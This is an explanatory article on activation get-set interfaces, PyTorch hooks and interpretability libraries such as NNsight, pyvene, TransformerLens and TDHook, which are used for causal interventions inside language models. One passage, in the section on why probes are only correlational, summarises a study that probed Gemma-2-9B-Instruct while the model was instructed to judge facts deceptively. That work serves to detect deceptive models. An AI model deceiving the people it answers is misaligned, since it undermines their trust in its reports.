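# Reading and overwriting model activations with get-set interfaces, and using them for causal analysis

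## What it means to read and to overwrite an activation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. Each value it computes along the way, on a given run, is an activation. Activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher running the network can read one, or overwrite it with a different number and let the calculation continue. A get-set interface is software that offers these two operations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use such interfaces to find out which intermediate values an output depends on.

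### A forward pass through a transformer

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One run of a network from input to output is called a forward pass. Suppose the input is "The nurse said that" and the model has to predict the next word. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, so at any depth that vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its width can range from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

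A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head computes a "value vector" from the residual stream at each position. At every position, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors there and at earlier positions, multiplies the average by a matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream there. The head computes the weights in this average anew for each prompt, so they are activations too. Attention can thus add information about the nurse to the vector at "that".

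The other part is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which treats each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its width, passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the expanded middle are the MLP's neurons. If x is the residual stream at one position, and we leave out some rescaling steps, a layer computes:

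- x′ = x + the outputs of all heads at this position
- x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that after "The nurse said that", GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, assigns about 22.4% probability to "she" and 3.1% to "he".

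To intervene in such a run, a researcher has to specify the site of the intervention, which consists of a module (a named unit of the model, such as a layer), a token position and, where it matters, a particular head, neuron or direction (a weighted combination of neurons). TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a documentation page for an open-source interpretability library, lists the standard sites of a transformer by name. For example, `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream entering block 5. It is an array with one axis each for the prompts in the batch, the token positions and the width of the stream. The residual stream at "nurse" is one slice of that array.

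### Getting and setting in a network of three units

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes three whole numbers i, j and k and returns their sum. Three hidden units stand between input and output:

- unit 1 = i + j
- unit 2 = i + j + k
- unit 3 = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the value of hidden unit 2. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), they take the values 9, 15 and 6, and the output is 15.

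A getter reads an activation during the forward pass without changing the computation. A getter at unit 1 returns 3 on the first of these inputs and 9 on the other. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the formal notation GetVals(M, input, V) for the values that the variable V takes when the model M processes the input.

A setter replaces an activation, and all later computation that depends on that site uses the new value. The replacement often comes from another run. Suppose the base run, which is the forward pass that the researcher modifies, has input (1, 2, 3), and the source run, which supplies the value, has input (4, 5, 6). Writing the source value 15 into unit 2 changes the output of the base run from 6 to 15. Writing the source value 9 into unit 1 does not change the output, because the output weight on unit 1 is zero and unit 2 is computed from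 the inputs, not from unit 1.

Now change the output weights to 1, 0 and 1. The network still adds three numbers correctly, but it does so in two steps, by adding unit 3 to the subtotal in unit 1. Call this version the two-step adder and the original the copying adder. On every possible input, the two have identical hidden values and identical outputs, so no getter can tell them apart. A setter can:

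| Base run on (1, 2, 3) | Output of the copying adder | Output of the two-step adder |
|---|---|---|
| No overwriting | 6 | 6 |
| Unit 1 set to 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Unit 2 set to 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Unit 3 set to 6 | 6 | 9 |

You can answer this question by looking at the weights when a network has only three units. That is rarely practical with billions of weights and dozens of layers, so overwriting an activation is the more direct test.

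### Why reading alone is correlational

For years the standard tool for studying activations was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the length of the sentence, from the activations at one site. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in model activations.

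A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues built the copying adder to demonstrate this. A probe on unit 1 recovers i + j without error, although unit 1 has no influence on the output. Something similar can easily happen in a transformer. As Elhage and colleagues note, information that enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, so a probe may pick up information left over from an earlier step. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, assign random labels to word types. If a probe does equally well on random labels, we learn little about the model from it. Even if the probe passes this check, the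 model may not use the information.

Experiments on full-sized models suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, which was instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each one lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each one. Only 11 to 14% of the top features appeared on both lists. Subtracting features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Subtracting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%.

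Some of that gap comes from how the features were selected, because they counted as shared only if they had shown influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower when the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, at 10.5% against 5.9%. A more informative result is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading about five times as far as removing the shared features did, while changing fewer answers.

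The mismatch can also run in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the final layer, a probe can read the count accurately from the activations at image patches that contain objects, but overwriting those activations doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting the activations at the same patches does change the answer, but the probe reads the count poorly, so a researcher who relied on probe accuracy to find where the count affects the answer would pick the wrong layer.

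Probes are still useful, but a successful one is best treated as a lead to follow up with an intervention. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode which broader concept a narrower one belongs to. Two Llama models scored relatively well both on decoding the relation and on changing word predictions through it. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often decodable but gave only weak control over the predictions. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

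### Overwriting as an intervention

The distinction between seeing a value and setting it comes from the study of causality, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it a notation. Conditioning on Z = z means looking only at the cases where Z happens to equal z. The expression do(Z = z) denotes forcing Z to equal z, regardless of what would normally determine it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With everything turned up, gas and flame are both at 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention that forces the flame down to 1 replaces the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leaves all the other equations alone. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the change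 affects only things that depend on the flame. Someone who saw the low flame without knowing about the intervention would wrongly guess that the gas was low.

A neural network is a system of equations, one for each activation. A setter implements the do-operator on this system by replacing the equation for one activation with a chosen value and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accordingly treat a network's computation graph as a causal graph whose nodes include neurons and attention heads.

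Vig and colleagues point out that a researcher can run a language model on the same input under any intervention and see the output. Few other sciences can intervene this cleanly. A doctor who gives a patient drug A can never learn what drug B would have done for the same patient at the same moment, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Clinical trials get around it by comparing averages over groups. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt, the probability of "he" rose from 3.1% to 31.5% and that of "she" fell from 22.4% to 2.4%. They could then restore the original sentence and give a single neuron the value it had taken under "man". Repeating the experiment gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Geiger and colleagues describe neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems" for this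 reason.

This precision applies only to setting the activation, not to interpreting the result. If changing a vector of several thousand numbers changes the output, we still do not know what the vector represents. A setter also accepts values that the model would never produce by itself.

### Changing an activation and changing the weights

Weights are numbers that a network learns in training and applies to every input, whereas activations last only for one run. Setting unit 2 of the copying adder to 15 affects one forward pass, and the next run on (1, 2, 3) gives 6 again. Doubling the output weight on unit 2 affects every run until someone reverses it, so (1, 2, 3) gives 12 and (4, 5, 6) gives 30.

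Overwriting an activation sometimes has the same effect as changing the weights. For example, setting unit 2 to zero on every run is equivalent to setting its output weight to zero. But a value taken from a source run depends on the source, so no single change to the weights can reproduce it. Transformers also apply the same weights at every token position, so editing a layer's weights affects every word in the prompt, while a setter can overwrite the vector at "nurse" without overwriting the one at "said".

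### Where the practice came from

Mueller and colleagues trace the current wave of internal interventions to 2017 and 2018. Some early studies forced individual neurons on or off in networks that generate images. Another, by Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018, used a trained probe to work out how to modify a language model's activations. Interest widened in 2020, when Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They found the effect concentrated in a small part of the network. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

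In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. It moves an activation from one run into another to test whether a site plays the role of a particular variable in an algorithm. They studied BERT, a Google language model, on a task that involves reversing a logical relation when a sentence contains "not". Using about 7 million interventions at one site, they found several groups of examples on which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts. The largest group contained 98 of the 2,678 examples in the dataset. The 2021 paper with the three-number adder developed the intervention into a general method.

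For small models, researchers could already intercept activations with hooks, functions that the PyTorch framework calls when a module runs. That approach did not carry over easily to models too large for one machine. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published a description of *Garcon*, the internal tool Anthropic built for this problem. Garcon runs the model on a server and exposes named points inside it, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. (Garcon calls these "probe points", but they are unrelated to probe classifiers.) A researcher attaches a function to a point. If the function returns a new array, that array replaces the activation, and if it returns nothing, the model keeps the original value. Researchers access the weights through a separate command. Anthropic's team reported using Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability work. After leaving that team, Neel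 Nanda wrote TransformerLens to give outside researchers similar tools, and he credits Garcon as a heavy influence on its core features.

With such a tool, a researcher chooses a site, checks that the write took effect, and states the causal question the experiment should answer. The researcher chooses a replacement value and a measure of the change in output based on that question. Before drawing conclusions, the researcher also has to ask whether the model could have produced the replacement activation by itself.

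## How hooks and get-set interfaces work

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a Python framework that builds a network out of modules. A module usually holds weights, and it has a `forward` method that computes its output from its input. Modules can contain other modules. For example, a Llama model contains a list of layers, each with an attention module and an MLP module, and the MLP module contains three weight matrices that are themselves modules. Before and after running a module's `forward`, PyTorch runs any hooks the user has attached to that module. Poupart (2025) notes in *TDHook* that most interpretability libraries rely on hooks at their core, so many of the libraries' strengths and limits follow from how hooks work.

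### Hooks in PyTorch

Three kinds of hook matter for reading and overwriting activations:

| Hook | When PyTorch runs it | What it receives | What a returned value replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pre-hook | Just before the module's `forward` | The module and its inputs | The inputs |
| Forward hook | Just after the module's `forward` | The module, its inputs and its output | The output |
| Full backward hook | During the backward pass, which computes gradients | The module and the gradients at its inputs and output | The gradients at its inputs |

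PyTorch replaces the original value with whatever a hook returns, unless the hook returns `None`, as a Python function does when it has no return statement. A getter can therefore be a forward hook that stores the output in a variable and returns `None`, and a setter can be a forward hook that returns a new output. Hooks receive a module's inputs as a tuple, because a module may take several. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*, a pre-hook can return either a tuple or a single value, which PyTorch wraps in a tuple.

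A hook can change an activation even if it returns `None`, because PyTorch passes it the tensor (array) that holds the activation, not a copy. If the hook writes new numbers into that tensor, the model continues with the new numbers. A forward hook can also write into a module's input, but `forward` has already finished by then, so the module's own output does not change.

That last detail comes from PyTorch's description of module hooks, which the documentation of Deepchecks and typhon reproduces because some classes in these libraries inherit PyTorch's hook methods. According to the same text, a hook normally receives only positional arguments, which the calling code passes without a name. In Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which supplies the code for most open language models, the Llama layer passes the attention module's main input by name, so an ordinary pre-hook on that module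 receives an empty tuple. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` also gives it a dictionary of the named arguments, and a pre-hook that changes an input must then return both the tuple and the dictionary.

Hooks on the same module run in the order the researcher registered them, unless `prepend=True` moves one to the front. PyTorch also has global hooks, which run for every module, before that module's own hooks. A warning in PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* restricts global hooks to debugging and profiling.

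Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. Until then, the hook runs on every forward pass, including those in later experiments.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a chosen number, such as a logit, changes as an earlier value changes. PyTorch records the operations in a forward pass. In the backward pass, it works through this record from the last operation to the first and computes the gradient at each value. Training uses gradients to adjust weights. In intervention research, they help find a replacement value with a particular effect.

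A backward hook can read or change a gradient. In an example from TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook multiplies the gradient at the end of block 5 by 0.1. This doesn't change the model's output on that run, because the forward pass is already over. Only the gradients that reach block 5 and earlier parts of the model become smaller.

Setters also affect gradients, and the effect depends on how they compute the new value. In the two-step adder from the previous section, setting unit 1 (the subtotal i + j) to the constant 9 changed the output on (1, 2, 3) to 12. Adding 6 to unit 1 also gives 12. The constant makes the output independent of i, so the gradient with respect to i is 0. That gradient is 1 when the setter adds 6, because the output still rises by 1 whenever i does. A researcher who needs gradients at an early layer should therefore avoid overwriting everything between that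 layer and the output with constants.

Gradients can also reach the replacement value. The documentation of graphpatch, a library for activation patching, includes an example that starts with a vector of zeros and adds it to an activation. After each run, the code measures how far the output is from the desired one, computes the gradient of that error with respect to the vector, and adjusts the vector slightly. The model's weights don't need to change.

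### One intervention written twice

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) introduces the NNsight library with an intervention on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt is "The truth is the". When three neurons in layer 16 are set to 10 at the last token, the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

In Llama, each MLP has 14,336 neurons, and the module that shrinks them back to the width of the residual stream is `down_proj`. The neurons' values are the input to this module, so a pre-hook can overwrite them. With the model and the tokenised prompt already loaded, the intervention looks like this in plain PyTorch:

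```python
site = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

def force_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

handle = site.register_forward_pre_hook(force_neurons)
result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The index `[:, -1, neurons]` selects all prompts in the batch, the last token position and the three neurons. The function has no return statement, but it still changes the activation because it writes into the tensor. In NNsight, with `model` now standing for the same network inside NNsight's wrapper, the intervention is a trace:

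```python
site = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    site.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The line that sets the neurons to 10 takes the place of the hook function, and NNsight manages the hooks. Calling `.save()` keeps the logits available after the block ends. NNsight discards any unsaved values.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines for the hook version of the intervention and three for the trace. The difference is small for a single site, but it grows when an experiment reads several activations, computes something from them and writes the result elsewhere. With raw hooks, each site needs its own function, and the functions have to pass values through shared variables. In a trace, the same steps are consecutive lines of ordinary code.

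### Getters and setters as edges of a graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give getters and setters a precise definition. They describe the model as a computation graph with two types of node, values and operations. An arrow leads from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. In NNsight, the operations are modules. The researcher's own code forms another graph of the same type, the intervention graph, and two sets of edges connect it to the model:

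- A getter edge runs from a value in the model to an operation in the intervention graph.
- A setter edge runs from a value in the intervention graph to an operation in the model, which uses that value in place of its usual input.

In the truth example, a getter edge takes the input of `down_proj` out of the model. The researcher's code sets three of the numbers to 10, and a setter edge delivers the result to `down_proj`. Another getter edge takes out the final logits so the researcher can save them.

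The merged graph must not contain a cycle, meaning that following the arrows from a value must never lead back to it. For example, the two-step adder's output on (1, 2, 3) is unit 1 plus 3. Setting unit 1 to the output of the same run would require the output to equal itself plus 3, which is impossible.

To rule out cycles, the paper requires that if a getter edge runs from a model value v to an intervention operation a′, and a setter edge runs from an intervention value v′ to a model operation a, there must be no path from a to v and none from v′ to a′.

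Taken literally, this condition forbids too much. There is a path from a to v whenever an experiment writes to an early part of the model and reads a later part that depends on it, which is how we normally measure the effect of an intervention. In the paper's own example, a is `down_proj` in layer 16 and v is the model's final output. The other half of the condition is also too strict, because it would stop a researcher from writing the number 10 into the model and then using the same 10 in a calculation on the output, which is harmless.

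The rule must exclude any written value that depends on a reading that itself depends on the write. With one getter and one setter, this happens only when there is both a path from a to v inside the model and a path from a′ to v′ inside the intervention graph. Longer cycles can pass through several getters and setters, so the general requirement is that the merged graph has no cycle. In an experiment, this means that a written value may not depend on anything computed after the write.

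For example, a researcher cannot overwrite layer 3 with a value that depends on layer 10 of the same run. With two runs, the researcher can read layer 10 in a source run and then write that value into layer 3 of a separate base run. The write cannot affect the source run, which has already finished.

### When the code in a trace runs

A trace contains code that uses activations that do not exist yet when Python reaches the block. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues solved this with deferred execution, which records the code first and runs it later. Reading an activation returned a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder added a node to the intervention graph. When the block ended, NNsight ran the model and the graph together. Because the finished graph describes the whole experiment, a researcher can store it or send it to a server that hosts a larger model. The researcher can also catch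 some errors early with PyTorch's fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no contents.

TDHook, Poupart's library, follows a similar pattern. The researcher wraps a model and opens a run context with inputs. Each get or set inside the context registers a hook on the model, and each get returns a proxy, which is a placeholder for a future value. When the context ends, the model runs and the hooks fill a cache with the activations. The researcher can then read each proxy's value. TDHook removes the hooks automatically. It can also stop the computation at a chosen layer, which is useful when the researcher does not need the final output.

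A placeholder has no value while the researcher's code is being recorded, which makes some ordinary Python awkward. A statement such as "if this activation is above 5, set it to zero" needs the number at once. NNsight now avoids this problem by running the researcher's code during the forward pass. NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide that the project provides for AI coding agents, describes the mechanism:

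1. NNsight extracts the code inside the block and compiles it into a function.
2. The function starts in a worker thread, a separate line of execution that can pause while the model runs.
3. When the code asks for the output of, say, layer 5, the thread waits.
4. The model runs until layer 5 has produced its output. A PyTorch hook then passes the actual tensor to the thread, and the model pauses.
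5. The researcher's code reads or overwrites the tensor and continues until it needs another activation or reaches its end. The model then resumes.

The values in a trace are therefore real tensors instead of proxies, so printing and `if` statements work normally. This has been the case since version 0.5, according to the guide. NNsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, still interleaves the intervention code with the forward pass, and according to its release page, users should write an intervention "in the order it happens".

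Code must now follow this order. If it requests layer 5 and then layer 2, the second request fails because the model has already passed layer 2. *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide from NDIF, the team that runs NNsight's remote service, demonstrates the error with layers 2 and 1. The order also applies within a layer, so the code must request the attention output before the MLP output. A researcher who needs a different order can put the requests into separate `invoke` blocks, each of which gets its own thread. To read gradients, the researcher opens a separate block for the backward pass and works from the last layer to the first, because PyTorch computes gradients in that order.

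Running the code in sequence also makes cycles impossible, since code that has waited for layer 10 can no longer write to layer 3. But it also excludes some valid experiments. For example, reading layer 5 before layer 2 creates no cycle in a graph, but it fails in a single thread. This is a minor inconvenience for most experiments, and real tensors are easier to work with than proxies.

### Configurations, callbacks and compiled graphs

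Other libraries specify the same interventions differently. In pyvene, a library from Stanford University (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the researcher describes an intervention as data, in a configuration that specifies a layer, a component such as the MLP output, and a type of intervention, such as replacing a value, adding to it or collecting it. pyvene uses this configuration to attach getter and setter hooks to the model. The researcher supplies the inputs and token positions when running the model.

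In one pyvene example, the base input for GPT-2 is "The capital of Spain is" and the source input is "The capital of Italy is". pyvene runs the source input and stores three numbers from the output of the first MLP at the word "Italy". It then runs the base input and writes them into the same three places in that output at the word "Spain". The researcher doesn't have to write a hook function or code to store the activations between runs. Researchers can also easily save a configuration to a file and share it, so another team can repeat the exact intervention.

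This design helps most with complicated schemes. Wu and colleagues show one that involves three runs:

- In a run on "The language of Spain is", pyvene reads the residual stream at "language" after layer 3.
- It writes this vector over the one at "capital" in a run on "The capital of Italy is". This modified run should now be about the language of Italy.
- It reads the vector at "is" after layer 10 of the modified run and writes it into the same position in a run on "The capital of Spain is".

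"Italian" is among the five most likely next words, which is consistent with the idea behind the experiment but is fairly weak evidence for it.

Interventions in pyvene can also have trainable parameters. Suppose we want to find a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that carries a country's capital. pyvene can replace the base run's value along a candidate direction with the source run's value, measure how close the model comes to answering "Rome" for the Spanish prompt, and use the gradient to improve the direction. Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, points out that a representation found this way is not the original one, because training produced it. A good result shows that the direction can control the answer, but doesn't necessarily show that the model normally uses it.

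pyvene can also intervene at a single step in networks that apply the same module many times. A recurrent network runs one module at each step of a sequence, and a plain PyTorch hook on that module fires every time. pyvene tracks the step for each hook and applies the intervention only at the chosen step. The same issue arises when a language model generates text, because every layer runs again for each new token.

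TransformerLens stays much closer to PyTorch's own hooks. It adds modules called hook points to the model, which return their input unchanged. Each hook point has a name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` for the query vectors that the heads in block 5 use to compute their attention weights. (The library's older model class uses this name. The newer one uses `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out`, but has a compatibility mode that accepts both.) The researcher writes a callback, a function that takes a tensor and the hook point and returns `None` or a replacement tensor of the same shape. The callback can look up the hook point's name, so it can serve many sites.

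To patch an activation, the researcher first calls `run_with_cache` on the source prompt, which returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. The researcher then calls `run_with_hooks` on the base prompt with a callback that returns the stored activation. TransformerLens removes the callback after that run. Hooks added with `add_hook` remain until the researcher removes them, as in PyTorch.

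graphpatch doesn't use the model's modules as its unit of intervention. It uses PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, to extract a graph of the individual operations, and gives each one a name. For example, `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3` is a multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th layer. The researcher attaches patches to these names, and graphpatch applies them in the order listed. If a patch that records the value comes before one that sets it to zero, the researcher gets the original value while the rest of the model computes with zeros.

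### Values inside a module

An ordinary hook can't access the multiplication in that example. Yu, Xiong and colleagues note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) that PyTorch's forward hooks are limited to module boundaries. These hooks expose a module's inputs and output, but not the intermediate values computed inside `forward`.

Whether a hook can reach a value can depend on how someone happened to write the model's code. Llama computes the neurons in the truth example by multiplying two vectors in a line of code rather than in a module. A hook can reach the product only because the next step, `down_proj`, is a module that takes it as input. If several later steps used the product, the researcher would have to overwrite the input of every one. Similarly, a hook can read GPT-2's attention weights, as in Wu's tutorial, because they happen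 to be the input to `attn_dropout`, a module that randomly sets some weights to zero during training and has no effect in normal use.

There are three ways to get at the remaining values. One is to add modules to the model's code at the places of interest, as TransformerLens does with its hook points. This works for any value the code computes, but someone has to edit the code for each type of model. Yu and colleagues use the same idea in DMI-Lib, a library for monitoring language models while they serve users. Adding a hook point takes two lines of code, but these hook points only read values. Each one copies the tensor into a separate buffer and leaves the original unchanged.

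Because graphpatch compiles the model, researchers can read or overwrite the result of any operation the compiler finds without editing the model. But `torch.compile` does not support all Python code. When it fails on part of a model, graphpatch gives access only to that part's inputs, outputs and stored parameters, which is roughly what module hooks offer. The library also cannot compile Hugging Face models with the key-value cache switched on. This cache stores results for earlier tokens to save time during text generation.

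NNsight uses source tracing to give access to operations inside a module. When a researcher accesses `.source` on a module, NNsight rewrites the module's `forward` method to intercept each function call inside it. Printing `.source` shows the code with a name beside each operation, such as `attention_interface_0` for the call that computes attention in GPT-2. The researcher can then read or overwrite that operation's inputs and output as if it were a module, and can trace further into the functions it calls. graphpatch's documentation is out of date in listing NNsight as limited to module inputs and outputs.

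The drawback is that the names come from the model's code, which can change. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) uses source tracing to give researchers access to attention weights under the same name in many models. Dumas warns that a new release of Hugging Face's library can break this, for instance by renaming a variable. So when nnterp loads a model, it checks that the weights it has found add up to 1, as attention weights should.

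None of these methods can retrieve a value the model never stores. Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, process the attention weights in small blocks and never write the full table to the GPU's main memory. Yu and colleagues therefore mark attention weights as inaccessible in their tests unless someone modifies the low-level GPU code. nnterp switches to eager attention, a slower implementation that stores them.

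Adding a hook point can slightly change the output of a model that a compiler has optimised. The compiler often merges several operations into one, and a hook point between them forces the model to store the intermediate value. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Most hook points left the output identical to the last bit. Those on the query and key vectors changed it slightly when the model used 16-bit numbers, because storing the vectors rounded off digits that the merged operation would have kept. The difference disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

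## Choosing a library and a place to run it

Every library described so far can patch an activation in a small language model. They differ mainly in which models they support, whether a site has the same name in each model, and how much analysis code they include. If the model is too large for the researcher's own GPUs, or the experiment generates a lot of text, where the model runs usually matters more than which library is used.

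### Matching the library to the experiment

| Library | Models | Same site names across models | Main reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Any PyTorch model | No | One or two sites, nothing extra to install |
| NNsight | Any PyTorch model | No | Interventions in ordinary Python, remote execution |
| nnterp | 50+ language model variants | Yes | NNsight experiments on several models |
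| TransformerLens 3 | 9,000+ language models | Yes | Named sites inside each layer, many tutorials |
| pyvene | Any PyTorch model | For transformers with a built-in mapping | Interventions saved as configurations, or trained |
| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | No | 25+ ready-made methods, models with several inputs or outputs |

All of these run the model in ordinary PyTorch, so they can compute gradients. The fast inference engines discussed below run only forward passes, so they can't be used for experiments that train a direction or a replacement value.

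Fewer libraries suit models other than language models. Poupart applies TDHook to a chess network that returns both a choice of move and the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Libraries designed around language models don't handle such outputs easily. For attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, Poupart recommends Captum, a PyTorch library that has more than 35 ready-made methods but no setters.

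### Wrapping the original model instead of rebuilding it

Uniform site names let a researcher write an experiment once and run it on several models. TransformerLens originally achieved this by loading each model's weights into its own implementation of a transformer. Someone had to reimplement each new architecture in the library, and Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any difference from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". If the library's version handled one normalisation step slightly differently, it might still produce fluent text, but its activations would differ from the original model's, so a patching result might not carry over.

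TransformerLens 3, released in April 2026, runs the Hugging Face code directly, which removes the errors that came from reimplementing it. Its new class, TransformerBridge, uses an adapter for each architecture that specifies which Hugging Face modules are the embedding, the attention, the MLP and so on, and attaches hook points with uniform names to them. An adapter can still attach a name to the wrong module, so contributors have to run tests that compare each adapter's output with the original model's.

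An adapter is also less work than a new implementation. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, while version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures, including preliminary support for Mamba, which processes text recurrently instead of with attention.

The change also affects the numbers that a getter returns. Earlier versions simplified the weights on loading without changing the model's predictions. For example, a transformer normalises a vector, multiplies each number in it by a learned gain, and then applies a matrix. If a normalised value is 3, the gain is 2 and the weight is 5, the result is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30. The old loader merged the gain into the weight, making it 10, so the result was still 30. But a getter just before the weight returned 3, whereas in the original model it returns 6.

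According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the bridge keeps the original weights by default, and calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. A probe or steering vector (a vector added to an activation to change the model's behaviour) from an old notebook may not work on a new model with unprocessed weights. The guide says that moving working code is not urgent, although Larson intends to remove the old class in the next major version. Splitting a model across several GPUs was still unsettled under the bridge when both documents appeared.

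nnterp achieves uniform names on top of NNsight. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. nnterp renames both to `layers`, and does the same for the attention, the MLP, the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits. The original names still work.

It also standardises what a getter returns. A layer outputs a tensor in some models, and in others a tuple whose first element is that tensor. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from a tuple to a tensor, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. `output[0]` takes the tensor out of a tuple, but if the output is already a tensor, it selects the first prompt in the batch. An intervention meant for 32 prompts then changes only one, and Python raises no error. In nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` always refers to the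 tensor. nnterp's automatic checks caught the change on the day version 4.54 was released.

nnterp includes three common methods. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, to see which next word the model would predict from there. Patchscope moves an activation into a different prompt, and activation steering adds a vector at a chosen layer. For finer sites such as individual MLP neurons, Dumas's 2025 paper lists standard names only as future work, so the researcher has to use NNsight directly.

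### Speed on the researcher's own hardware

Speed is rarely a reason to prefer one library for a single round of patching. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries, including baukit, a small set of utilities for reading and editing activations. They used a batch of 32 prompts on a machine with four H100 GPUs.

| Library (2024 versions) | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL |
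|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 s | 0.35 s | 0.07 s |
| pyvene | 5.7 s | 0.35 s | 0.07 s |
| NNsight | 6.0 s | 0.34 s | 0.07 s |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 s | 0.33 s | 0.21 s |

The paper attributes TransformerLens's slow loading to the conversion of weights into a standard format. Version 3 skips this conversion by default, so the gap in loading times may have closed. The paper also describes the patching times as comparable, which is true for Llama but not for GPT2-XL, where TransformerLens took almost three times as long. All four libraries, especially NNsight, have changed a great deal since then, so these timings are mostly of historical interest.

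To benchmark TDHook against each competing library, Poupart took the task that the library's documentation uses to introduce new users, reproduced it in TDHook, and checked that the results agreed, though he could not reproduce TransformerLens's caching exactly. He then varied the random seed, model size, batch size and other settings more than a hundred times, and measured running time and memory use with and without a GPU.

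TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum on integrated gradients, an attribution method, when the task involved several outputs. Captum computes gradients for one output number at a time, which saves memory but takes longer. TDHook also needed about half as much disk space as TransformerLens. Poupart wrote TDHook, and every comparison is against it, so the benchmark shows little about how the other libraries compare with one another. The largest speed-up was in attribution, not overwriting, so it is no reason to expect faster patching.

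### Running an experiment on NDIF

Model size is a harder constraint. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that many researchers studied weak models even when stronger open ones were available. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%.

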